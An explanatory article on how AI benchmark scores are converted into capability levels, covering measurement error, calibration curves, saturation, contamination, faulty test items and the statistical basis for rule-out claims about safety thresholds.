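# Converting AI benchmark scores into capability levels: measurement error, flat curves and threshold claims

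## What does it mean to convert a benchmark score into a capability level?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers use benchmarks to find out how good AI systems are at skills such as programming, biology or hacking. Each task is called an item, and the benchmark score is usually the share of items a system gets right. People then use scores for purposes beyond the test, such as to rank systems, plot trends and help decide whether a new system needs extra safeguards before release.

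Suppose a new model solves 140 of the 200 items on a benchmark, a score of 70%. The company that built it has promised stricter security for models that reach a stated level of ability, and someone there has to decide whether this model has reached it. The score alone isn't enough to decide, because plenty of weak models score 70% if the items are easy, while 70% may be exceptional if they are very hard. The company needs to convert the percentage into a capability level, which is a position on a scale of ability that exists apart from any one test.

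Nobody observes a capability level. Evaluators see answers, and they infer the level from the answers with the help of some assumptions. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this holds even for people who think they are only reporting an average. The average has a theory behind it, classical test theory, which psychometricians (the statisticians of mental testing) developed in the early 20th century. An observed score φ is a true score θ plus a random error ε:

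φ = θ + ε

The error averages out to zero and is unrelated to the test-taker's ability. On this theory, capability is average performance on questions of this sort. That definition is enough to compare two models on one test, but not to compare models that took different tests, or to compare a model with a level that isn't stated as a percentage.

*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is average performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is average performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Claims about capability are nearly always about generalized accuracy, so the 200 items matter as a sample of that wider universe.

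### The calibration curve and its inverse

The conversion runs through a calibration curve, a function that gives the expected score at each capability level. Evaluators mostly use the logistic curve, an S-shape that climbs from 0% to 100%:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α sets how fast the score rises as capability increases through the benchmark's range. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a fairly modest reason for the curve's shape. They suppose that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with capability, except where the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy, and they smooth the curve where it levels off at each end.

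Give the benchmark in the example a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, both made up. The expected scores at three capability levels are then:

- C = 2.0: σ(0) = 50%
- C = 2.5: σ(1) = 73%
- C = 3.0: σ(2) = 88%

The step from 2.0 to 2.5 adds 23 percentage points, the step from 2.5 to 3.0 adds 15, and the step from 3.0 to 3.5 would add only 7.

Conversion reads the curve backwards. Write s for the score. The odds of a correct answer, s/(1 − s), equal e^(α(C − D)), so taking the logarithm, dividing by α and adding D gives

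C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α

At a score of 70%, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Their natural logarithm is 0.85, and half of that is 0.42, so the model's capability level is about 2.42. If the company set its stated level at 3.0, the model falls short by more than half a unit.

Small changes to the curve change this estimate. Ho and colleagues note that a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions typically starts at 25%, the score expected from pure guessing. If the example were such a benchmark, a score of 70% would be only 60% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. Applying the same formula to 60% gives a lower estimate, 2.20, because some of the right answers were lucky guesses.

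The scale itself is a convention. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves all the expected scores as they were, and so does adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore pin the scale to one older benchmark, WinoGrande, which they give a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale OpenAI's GPT-5 comes out at around 2.6, and they admit that it isn't clear what this means by itself. (The evaluation group METR gets round the difficulty by using a scale with familiar units, the time a skilled human needs for a task.)

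### Where the curve comes from

Calibration is a term from metrology, the science of measurement. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's vocabulary, defines it as two steps. The first is to measure standards whose values are known and establish how the instrument's readings relate to those values. The second is to use that relation to convert a new reading into a result. For example, a thermometer maker can put the instrument in melting ice and then in boiling water, mark the height of the liquid each time, and use the marks to work out other temperatures.

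A thermometer can be calibrated against melting ice, but no AI model has a capability that is known independently of its scores. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the same scores (1,324 of them in the work of Ho and colleagues). The curve is an estimate too, and any errors in it carry over into every conversion. Few models do well yet on the newest benchmarks, so most of the data sit on the flat bottom of the S, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. An error in the difficulty, D, changes the capability, C, by the same amount. An error in the slope, α, stretches or shrinks the distance between the model and the benchmark. With a slope of 1 instead of 2, the 70% in the example converts to 2.85.

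In JCGM's vocabulary, a calibration curve expresses a one-to-one relation between readings and values and contains no information about measurement uncertainty. JCGM uses a separate term, calibration diagram, for a strip in which one reading corresponds to a range of values, and the width of the strip is the uncertainty. Someone deciding about safeguards needs that range, which a single figure like 2.42 does not give.

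A benchmark's calibration curve relates capability to score. Forecasters use "calibration" differently, to describe how well stated probabilities match outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Both senses appear in writing about AI and are easy to confuse, but the benchmark curve does not show whether a model's confidence in its answers is justified.

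### Item response theory

The S-curve came to AI from educational testing. In the 1950s and 1960s, Frederic Lord at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld separately developed models that give each exam question its own S-curve. These models are known as item response theory (IRT). Each test-taker has an ability, and each question has a difficulty and, in most versions, a slope called its discrimination. Statisticians estimate all of these from the record of who got which question right. NCME, the US professional body for educational measurement, defines ability in this setting as "a theoretical value", analogous to the true score of classical test theory.

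A curve for a whole benchmark is roughly the average of the curves for its items. Suppose a benchmark has three equal-sized groups of items, with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, and every item has a slope of 2. A model at level 3.0 would be expected to score 98% on the easy group, 88% on the middle group and 50% on the hard group, for an average of 79%. If every item had a difficulty of 2, its expected score would be 88%. Spreading the difficulties makes the benchmark's curve shallower, which is why Ho and colleagues can interpret α as a measure of how widely the tasks vary.

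Working item by item also means that the capability estimate depends on more than the number of correct answers. Jo and Wilson tested seven openly available language models on eight small tasks and estimated capability under several theories. Plain accuracy and IRT mostly gave the same ranking of the models. But one of the Qwen models had the same accuracy on finding words that belong to a category as on recognising sarcasm, and IRT gave it a lower ability on the sarcasm task because the questions there were easier. Jo and Wilson object that evaluators choose between these two readings without saying so, though they don't claim that either is correct.

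All the formulas so far assume that capability is one number. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false but adopt it for simplicity. It fails in some areas, such as safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied IRT to a suite of safety benchmarks, on topics such as truthfulness and compliance with harmful requests, and found that the fitted model needed three abilities, rather than one, to summarise the results. Anyone who claims that a system has reached a level in such an area therefore has to specify which ability they mean.

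### Three ways to go wrong, and the posterior distribution

Even with one ability and a decent curve, a conversion can go wrong in three ways. First, the score is noisy, so another 200 comparable items, or a second run on the same ones, would have given a somewhat different percentage. Second, the curve can be flat, so a tiny difference in score corresponds to a large difference in capability. Epoch AI, the research organisation where Ho works, notes that a very good model and an extremely good one will both score 100%. Third, the curve can be nonmonotonic, meaning that the score falls at some point as capability rises, so one score can fit more than one level.

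A standard IRT model will not reveal a curve in which accuracy falls as ability rises, because the modeller has ruled it out in advance. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) follows the usual practice of restricting every item's slope to zero or more to exclude such curves. This assumption is sensible for most exam questions, but a good-looking fit is weak evidence that it holds.

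A careful conversion gives a probability for each capability level. Before seeing the score, an evaluator estimates how likely each level is from the model's predecessors, its size or its results on other tests. These estimates form the prior distribution. Bayes' rule then multiplies each level's prior probability by the probability of getting the observed score at that level, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The result is the posterior distribution.

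A simpler version of the example, with the arithmetic easier to follow, has a test of ten equally hard items, a model that gets seven right, and only three possible capability levels, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. One evaluator starts with equal probabilities for the three levels. Another is more sceptical and starts with 60% on 2.0, 30% on 2.5 and 10% on 3.0.

| Capability level | Expected score | Chance of exactly 7 right out of 10 | Posterior from the equal prior | Posterior from the sceptical prior |
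|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 12% | 25% | 45% |
| 2.5 | 73% | 26% | 56% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 88% | 8% | 18% | 5% |

Both evaluators saw the same seven answers, but one puts the chance that the model is at level 3.0 at 18% and the other puts it at 5%. The difference comes entirely from their priors.

A longer test reduces the influence of the prior. With 140 right out of 200, the probability of level 3.0 falls below one in a billion for both evaluators. But that probability isn't believable, because the calculation treats the curve as known exactly. If the slope is 1 instead of 2, a model at level 3.0 has an expected score of 73%, so a score of 70% would be unsurprising. The evaluator with the equal prior would then assign level 3.0 a probability of about 90%. Adding items to the test would not correct an error in the curve.

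### Capability thresholds and rule-out claims

The stated level in the example is a capability threshold, a level at which a developer or regulator has said that particular safeguards or decisions are required. Anthropic (2026) describes its original 2023 safety policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which stricter safeguards would apply if a model exceeded a certain capability level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

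Developers write such thresholds in words. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human help. That description doesn't give a value of C, so someone has to decide where it belongs on the scale. This is a second conversion, in addition to the one from the score, and there is no formula for it. The example assumed a threshold of 3.0.

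A rule-out claim is a claim that a system lies below a capability threshold. To support one, an evaluator needs both a best estimate below the threshold and a small enough probability that the system reaches it. In the ten-item test, the most likely level was 2.5, but an evaluator with the equal prior could hardly rule out 3.0, because that level still had an 18% probability. How small the probability must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

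Failing to rule out a capability level is also different from finding that a system has reached it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It did not claim that Astra had these capabilities, but it tightened its security controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the tighter controls.

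## How much error does a benchmark score carry before it is converted?

The model in the example got 140 of 200 items right, but it might have got 148 on comparable items, or 137 on a second run of the same ones, because language models choose their words partly at random. These random errors raise a score as often as they lower it, and they shrink as the evaluator collects more data. A bias shifts the score in the same direction every time. For example, if the model's training data included some of the answers, its score will be too high on every run. Classical test theory doesn't account for bias, because its error term averages out to zero, and the usual error bars don't cover it either.

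### The standard error of a score

The standard error is the typical size of the random error. For a score p on n items, each marked right or wrong and each unrelated to the others, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items. A model that scores 50% on it has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, and a model that scores 95% has one of about 1.5. Each point stands for more capability near the top of the calibration curve, so the smaller standard error doesn't mean that a strong model's capability is easier to measure. A score of 70% on 200 items has a standard error of 3.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) of about 64% to 76%. On the example's curve, those two scores convert to capability levels of roughly 2.3 and 2.6. Halving the standard error would take four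 times as many items.

Error bars are ordinary statistics, but they were still rare on question-and-answer benchmarks when Miller (2024) explained how to compute and report them in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions, so the standard error applies to accuracy across that population, which NIST calls generalized accuracy.

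Reporting of measurement error is still inconsistent. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, and most error bars that developers plot lack a clear label. An unlabelled bar is hard to interpret because a bar of one standard error contains the true value about two-thirds of the time, while a 95% interval is nearly twice as wide. Anthropic labelled some recent results as "bootstrap sampling within problems". Taken literally, that procedure would measure the variation between a model's answers to the same problem but not the variation due to which problems were on the test.

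The 1.96 rule also needs a reasonably large benchmark because it relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, found that the error bars are usually far too narrow on small benchmarks. In an extreme case, the formula gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets 30 out of 30, yet a model with a true success rate of 90% would get a perfect score about 4% of the time.

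### Related items count for less than their number

The formula treats every item as a fresh piece of evidence, and many benchmarks aren't built that way. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will probably miss several of them together. Suppose the items come in groups of m, and the scores of two items in the same group have a correlation of ρ. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, then grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

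SE² = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Grouping makes no difference when ρ is 0, and a whole group counts as one item when ρ is 1. If the 200 items in the example came in 40 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 2.2. The test would be only as precise as one with about 91 independent items, and the standard error would rise from 3.2 points to 4.8.

Real groups vary in size, so Miller borrows a more general formula from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. For every pair of items in the same group, it multiplies the two items' differences from the average score and adds these products to the variance. Miller computed it for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On RACE-H, a reading test, the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, so the 2,500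 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, another reading test, the ratio was 3.05, so the questions gave about as much precision as a ninth as many independent ones. Meta had published simple confidence intervals for its Llama 3 models, and Miller concluded that those for reading comprehension were likely too narrow.

Benchmark items can be related in ways that evaluators don't know about. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. They tried six statistical models of the abilities behind the answers, and under all six, some pairs of items remained correlated for reasons that the abilities did not explain. A clustered standard error corrects only for the groups an evaluator knows about, so it is probably still somewhat too small.

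### What repeated runs reduce

Running the model several times on each item is often cheaper than writing new items. To show how much it helps, Miller splits the variance into a part that comes from the choice of items, V_items, and a part that comes from the model's varying answers to the same item, V_runs. With K runs per item and the average of those runs as the item's score,

SE² = (V_items + V_runs/K)/n

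Only the second part shrinks as K grows. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the items. Then V_items is 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6, and a 200-item benchmark has these standard errors:

| Runs per item | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 |

Most of the benefit of repeated runs comes from the first few. Running 600 items once each would give as small an error as running these 200 items, no matter how many times they were repeated.

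When a model answers 200 items four times each, the four answers to one question also form a group, with a correlation of 1/3 in this example. The standard error is therefore 2.5 points, but mistakenly counting the answers as 800 independent ones would give 1.8. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, includes clustered standard errors for this reason. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats paraphrases the same way, estimating uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

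The opposite mistake is to run the whole benchmark a few times and report only the spread between runs, which leaves out the error from the choice of items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects that leading evaluations still do this. The practice makes sense only when the evaluator is interested in those particular items, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public or a famous unsolved problem.

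Wang also measured both kinds of noise in the difference between two models' scores on the same items. Across a very large number of model pairs, run-to-run noise was usually the larger, so repeated runs help with such comparisons. Much of the item noise cancels in them because similar models tend to fail the same items. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if an evaluator compares their separate averages from single runs. Comparing them item by item and averaging over many runs reduces that to between 2 and 4 points. The company with the safety threshold does not get this reduction, because it is comparing its model with a fixed level and the item noise does not cancel.

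Miller advises against another apparent shortcut, which is to lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero, the model gives more or less the same answer every time. If the items are true-or-false questions with the same even spread of success rates, an item the model used to get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a 40% item becomes one it always gets wrong. V_runs falls to zero but V_items rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is the same as for a single run at the original temperature, and averaging over runs can no longer reduce it. In a second example, where the success rates run from 1/3 to 1, lowering the temperature also biases the score, raising its expected value from 67% to 75%.

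### Wording, graders and agent software

Jo and Wilson extend the equation of classical test theory to cover choices like this one. They add three terms to the true score and random error: one for how the question is worded, one for settings such as temperature, and one for context, such as the standing instructions a model receives. Whether a term acts as noise or bias depends on what the evaluator varies. The effect of wording largely averages out across many natural wordings, but nearly every benchmark uses only one, so the full effect of that wording stays in the score and repeated runs will not reveal it.

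To measure the effect of wording, Jo and Wilson used the same seven models and eight tasks as in their comparison of accuracy with IRT, with between 146 and 500 questions per task. For each question, they drew 20 rewordings from a pool of about 150 and compared accuracy on the original wording with average accuracy across the rewordings. The two differed by up to 15 percentage points. Luck in the choice of questions can't explain the gap, because the questions were the same in both cases. The direction of the gap was also unpredictable. On a rhyming task, the original wording understated the accuracy of one Llama model and overstated that of a Qwen and a Gemma model. On a task about causal judgements, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one on the original wording but lower on average across the rewordings.

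These models have at most 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Jo and Wilson also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with five rewordings per question, and found smaller gaps of roughly 0 to 8 points on a film recommendation task and somewhat more on GPQA. Both models are also old now. Sensitivity to wording has probably kept falling as models improved, but even a 4-point gap would exceed the standard error of a 200-item test.

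Grading adds its own error. Evaluators often have another language model mark free-text answers, and a different judge model or a differently worded marking instruction would give different marks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recalculated the standard error to include this variation. In his applications to safety and political ideology, the naive standard error, which omits it, was 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected one, so the corrected figure was two to three times as large. Adding items narrows the error bar but does not reduce the error that comes from the judge. In data from the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, the naive 95% intervals therefore contained the right value less often as the sample grew.

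Hardy and colleagues give a broader accounting, dividing the variance in their leaderboard's scores among its sources. The dataset has one score for each model on each of six benchmarks.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which benchmark it was | 43% |
| Which contributor submitted the model | 8.6% |
| The model's architecture | 4.2% |
| How the model was tuned and deployed | 1.9% |
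| Combinations of these | 27% |
| Unexplained remainder | 15% |

In a separate calculation, they linked about 40% of the variance to model size. That figure overlaps with the others, so it can't be added to them.

Much of the variation in the table reflects real differences between benchmarks or models rather than error. The 43% comes from some benchmarks being harder than others, which a calibration curve already allows for. "Contributor" means the Hugging Face account that submitted the model, and Hardy and colleagues attribute its share mostly to differences in training data, computing power and tuning. The combinations are more worrying for conversion. About 11 percentage points of their 27% come from particular contributors, architectures or kinds of tuning doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. This variation becomes error when someone infers general ability from one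 benchmark. The unexplained remainder corresponds to a typical deviation of about 7 points, although some of it may be real ability that the categories failed to capture.

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by estimated general ability instead of leaderboard score, and the two rankings disagreed most at the top. Only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed in the top tenth. The new ranking has its own assumptions and may not be the correct one, but the disagreement matters for threshold decisions because they concern the strongest models.

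Tests of agents involve more choices. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it issue commands, read the results and continue until it finishes or reaches a limit. Whoever builds the program decides which tools the model has, how much of its earlier work it can see, and how much time or computing power it can use. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware differences and random events in the test environment as sources of variation. Jo and Wilson held settings of this kind fixed, and Hardy and colleagues had no category for agent software or computing budget, so their figures don't measure these effects. Strictly, an agent's score measures the combination of model, software and budget, so a second laboratory that changes any of them is measuring a different system.

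### Biases, and why a wider error bar doesn't repair them

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark items. The model can then reach an unrealistic score by memorising them, as Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Suppose 50 of the 200 items had leaked, and the model gets all 50 right from memory. It gets 60% of the other 150 right, or 90 items. Its total is again 140, or 70%, which converts to a capability level of 2.42, but its true score of 60% converts to 2.20. If a share c of the items has leaked and the model remembers them all, the bias is c(1 − p), where p is the true score. Here that is 10 percentage points. For a model with a true score of 90% it would be only 2.5 points, so the same leak inflates a weak model's score more than a strong one's.

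Selective reporting also pushes scores up. Kearns cites evidence that it has distorted comparisons of commercial models on Chatbot Arena. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, assuming the errors are independent. On the 200-item test, that is 5 points, even though each of the ten scores is unbiased on its own.

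Weak elicitation has the opposite effect. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, better tools, more attempts or further training. Suppose the agent software had cut the model off on 20 items that it was about to solve. With better software it would have got 160 right, or 80%, and its capability level would come out at 2.69. For a rule-out claim this is the more dangerous kind of bias, because it makes a model look further below the threshold than it is, and a determined user may later do the elicitation that the evaluator skipped. Contamination is more likely to cause a false alarm. The two can occur in the same test, but there's no reason to expect them to cancel. (Wrong answer keys are another source of downward bias, mainly for models good enough to be marked down by them.)

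Adding test items makes a biased score look more certain. With 200 items, the 95% interval around the company's score of 70% runs from 64% to 76%, which excludes the properly elicited score of 80%. With 2,000 items and the same faulty software, the interval would run from 68% to 72%.

Widening the error bar as a precaution is not enough either. Doubling its width gives an interval from 57% to 83%, which includes 80%. But the best estimate is still 70%, and half of the added width is at the bottom, where there was no reason to expect the correct score. If the software had lowered the score by 20 points instead of 10, even the doubled interval would have excluded the correct score of 90%.

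An evaluator who suspects a bias has to estimate its direction and size. If she thinks poor elicitation lowered the model's score by between 0 and 10 points, with every value equally likely, she should raise her estimate by 5 points to 75%. The uncertainty about the loss has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which combines with the original 3.2 (as the square root of the sum of squares) to give a standard error of 4.3. Testing another thousand items with the old software would not help her estimate the range of 0 to 10. She needs separate evidence for it, for example from giving the model better tools and a larger budget on a sample of the items it failed.

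## What happens to the error when a benchmark saturates?

Near the top of the calibration curve, the noise in a score shrinks, but the curve flattens faster, so the capability estimate becomes less precise. On a 200-item benchmark, the standard error of that estimate more than doubles as the score rises from 50% to 95%.

### Dividing by the steepness of the curve

Over a short enough stretch, a smooth curve is almost a straight line. At the company's score of 70%, the example's curve climbs at a rate of 42 percentage points per unit of capability. An error of 3.2 points in the score therefore becomes an error of 3.2/42, or about 0.08 units, in the capability level. The steepness of a logistic curve at a score s is α s(1 − s), so the general rule is

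SE(C) ≈ SE(s)/(α s(1 − s))

The product s(1 − s) peaks at 50% and falls to zero at both ends of the curve. It also appears in the standard error of a score on independent items, √(s(1 − s)/n), and putting that into the rule gives

SE(C) ≈ 1/(α√(n s(1 − s)))

The noise cancels only one square root of s(1 − s). The other stays in the denominator, so the error grows without limit as the score approaches 100%. For the example's benchmark, with 200 items and a slope of 2, the figures are:

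| Score | Standard error of the score (points) | Steepness (points per unit of capability) | Standard error of the capability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 50 | 0.07 |
| 70% | 3.2 | 42 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 18 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 9.5 | 0.16 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.36 |

Psychometricians usually plot information, which is the inverse of the squared standard error and adds up across items. An item that a model has a 95% chance of solving provides 19% of the information it would at 50%, and at 99% it provides only 4%. To match the precision of 43 items at a score of 50%, an evaluator would need about 226 items at 95%, or nearly 1,100 at 99%.

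The same division applies to other errors, some of which don't shrink as scores approach 100%. Suppose a badly worded instruction lowers every model's score by two percentage points. This reduces the capability estimate by about 0.04 units at a score of 50%, 0.2 units at 95%, and one unit at 99%.

### One wrong answer out of 43

The straight-line approximation itself becomes inaccurate near the ceiling. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* has 43 research-level mathematics problems. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the score for missing one problem.

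With so few items, it is better to calculate the interval exactly, by finding the lowest and highest true success rates compatible with the result, allowing a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The table also gives the results in log-odds, the ln(s/(1 − s)) term in the conversion formula.

| Correct out of 43 | Log-odds of the score | 95% interval for the true success rate | The same interval in log-odds |
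|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.05 | 35% to 67% | −0.6 to 0.7 |
| 42 | 3.7 | 88% to 99.9% | 2.0 to 7.4 |
| 43 | infinite | above 92% | above 2.4 |

The interval for 42 correct answers is about four times as wide as the one for 22. It extends 1.8 below the estimate and 3.7 above it, whereas the straight-line rule would give 2.0 on each side. The upper side is longer because much stronger models are harder to exclude than weaker ones. A model with a true success rate of 85% would get 42 or more of the 43 problems right less than 1% of the time. A model with a success rate of 99.9%, far up the flat part of the curve, would still miss at least one problem about 4% of the time.

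A perfect score gives no upper limit at all. The better the model, the more likely it is to get everything right, so no level is too high to fit the result. In a posterior distribution, the upper end then comes entirely from the prior. The perfect score is good evidence that the model has passed any threshold well below the benchmark's ceiling, but it can't support a rule-out claim about a higher one, unless the evaluator collects something besides right and wrong answers. (METR published a one-sided result of this kind in 2026, when it put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours".)

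Statistical software can't work with an infinite estimate, so analysts often clip perfect scores to a number slightly below 100%. Epoch AI does this for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability scale fitted to scores on many benchmarks. Its *Methodology* limits scores to between 0.001 and 0.999 because the statistical distribution used for them cannot produce exactly 0 or 1. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) lowers perfect scores by the same amount to build a capability scale for a price index.

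If an evaluator inverts the curve to estimate capability from a perfect score, the estimate depends on where the evaluator clips that score. Clipping to 99.9% gives log-odds of 6.9, while 99% gives 4.6 and 99.99% gives 9.2. The evaluator's choice alone produces these differences. In Zhu's statistical model, the noise in log-odds has the same typical deviation, about 0.45, at every score. On a 43-item test with clipping at 99.9%, getting the last problem right would move a model from 3.7 to 6.9, or about seven typical deviations.

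Epoch partly guards against this by including a model in the ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Every model therefore has some results from steeper parts of the curves.

### How quickly a benchmark loses its grip

The steeper a benchmark's slope α, the narrower the range of capability it covers. On the ECI, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty of 145.4 on this scale. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and models climb from 20% to 80% on it within about 13 ECI points. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the same climb takes about 35 points.

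Suppose the steep and shallow benchmarks each had 100 independent items. For a model at 145.4 ECI, the standard error would be about 1 ECI point on the steep benchmark and 2.5 on the shallow one. For a model 30 points higher, it would be about 11 points on the steep benchmark and 4.5 on the shallow one. With a slope of 0.21, the interval for a score of 42 out of 43 is 26 ECI points wide, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

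Ihle and Bynke, in *A benchmark is a sensor*, describe this as a design trade-off. A thousand questions of similar difficulty give a very precise reading over a narrow range, while a thousand of widely varying difficulty give a rougher reading over a wide range. To estimate the error, they measured how far actual scores scatter around each of Epoch's fitted curves and divided the scatter by the curve's steepness. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a hypothetical model that scored 50% would have an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and one that scored 95% would have an ECI of 176 ± 4.

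They warn readers to take the specific curves "with a huge grain of salt", mainly because they assumed that the scatter is equally large at every score, whereas in the data it tends to be smaller near the ends of the scale. With constant scatter, the error grows in proportion to 1/(s(1 − s)), which explains the roughly fivefold increase from 0.75 to 4. Epoch's current method instead makes the scatter proportional to √(s(1 − s)), as it would be for independent items. Starting from the same 0.75, that would give an error of about ± 1.7 at a score of 95%.

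The 0.75 is probably too small as well. It corresponds to a scatter of about 4 percentage points, calculated from the published figures in *A benchmark is a sensor*, but the ordinary standard error of a 50% score on the 48 private problems Tier 4 had at the time is about 7 points. All the models took the same problems, so the scatter between them leaves out the luck of which problems were on the test. Many models also scored near the bottom of the curve, where scores vary less.

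Ihle and Bynke's calculation also assumes that a model could score 95% on that version of Tier 4, which may not have been possible.

### Ceilings below 100%

If an answer key is wrong, or an automatic test rejects correct solutions, even a flawless model fails the item. When a flawless model would pass only a share u of the items, the calibration curve is u × σ(α(C − D)), which levels off at u. An evaluator who doesn't know about the faults will still convert scores with the ordinary curve, which levels off at 100%.

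Suppose a tenth of the items in the running example are broken in this way, and take the benchmark's difficulty of 2 and slope of 2 as correct for the sound items:

| True capability level | Expected score if all items were sound | Expected score with 10% broken | Level from the ordinary curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 45% | 1.90 |
| 3.0 | 88% | 79% | 2.67 |
| 3.5 | 95% | 86% | 2.90 |
| 4.0 | 98% | 88% | 3.01 |
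| 5.0 | 99.8% | 90% | 3.09 |

A model whose true level is 3.5, well above the company's threshold of 3.0, would appear to fall below it. No model, however capable, would have an expected score that converts to more than 3.10. The error bar doesn't reveal this problem, because the ordinary curve is still fairly steep at 90%. The evaluator would report a standard error of 0.12 for a model whose true level might be 4, 5 or higher.

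SWE-bench Verified is a real but messier case. It has 500 bugs and feature requests from public software projects, and a model's code has to pass tests that the model doesn't see. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that the description left out.

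That makes 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no fair attempt could pass them, the ceiling was 83.6% and the best models had nearly reached it. On the ordinary curve, which has a ceiling of 100%, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 in log-odds. With a ceiling of 83.6%, the same rise is a gain of 1.25, so the apparent slowdown could have been fairly rapid progress.

The last six points could also have come from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning referred to a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and correctly identified the later software release that introduced it. OpenAI also found that its own models and those from Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of the problems or their solutions. Faulty tests therefore lowered the scores while contamination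 raised them, and the audit doesn't show how much of the six-point gain came from better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

The history of FrontierMath shows how easily people can mistake broken problems for a limit of the models. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) pooled all its runs of many models on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark. At least one model had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch guessed that endless further runwould not take this above 70%. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which left about 20% that it thought were probably out of reach for models at that time. As a check, it ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no model had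 solved, and every run failed. This was reasonable evidence that more attempts wouldn't help, but wrong answer keys would have produced the same result.

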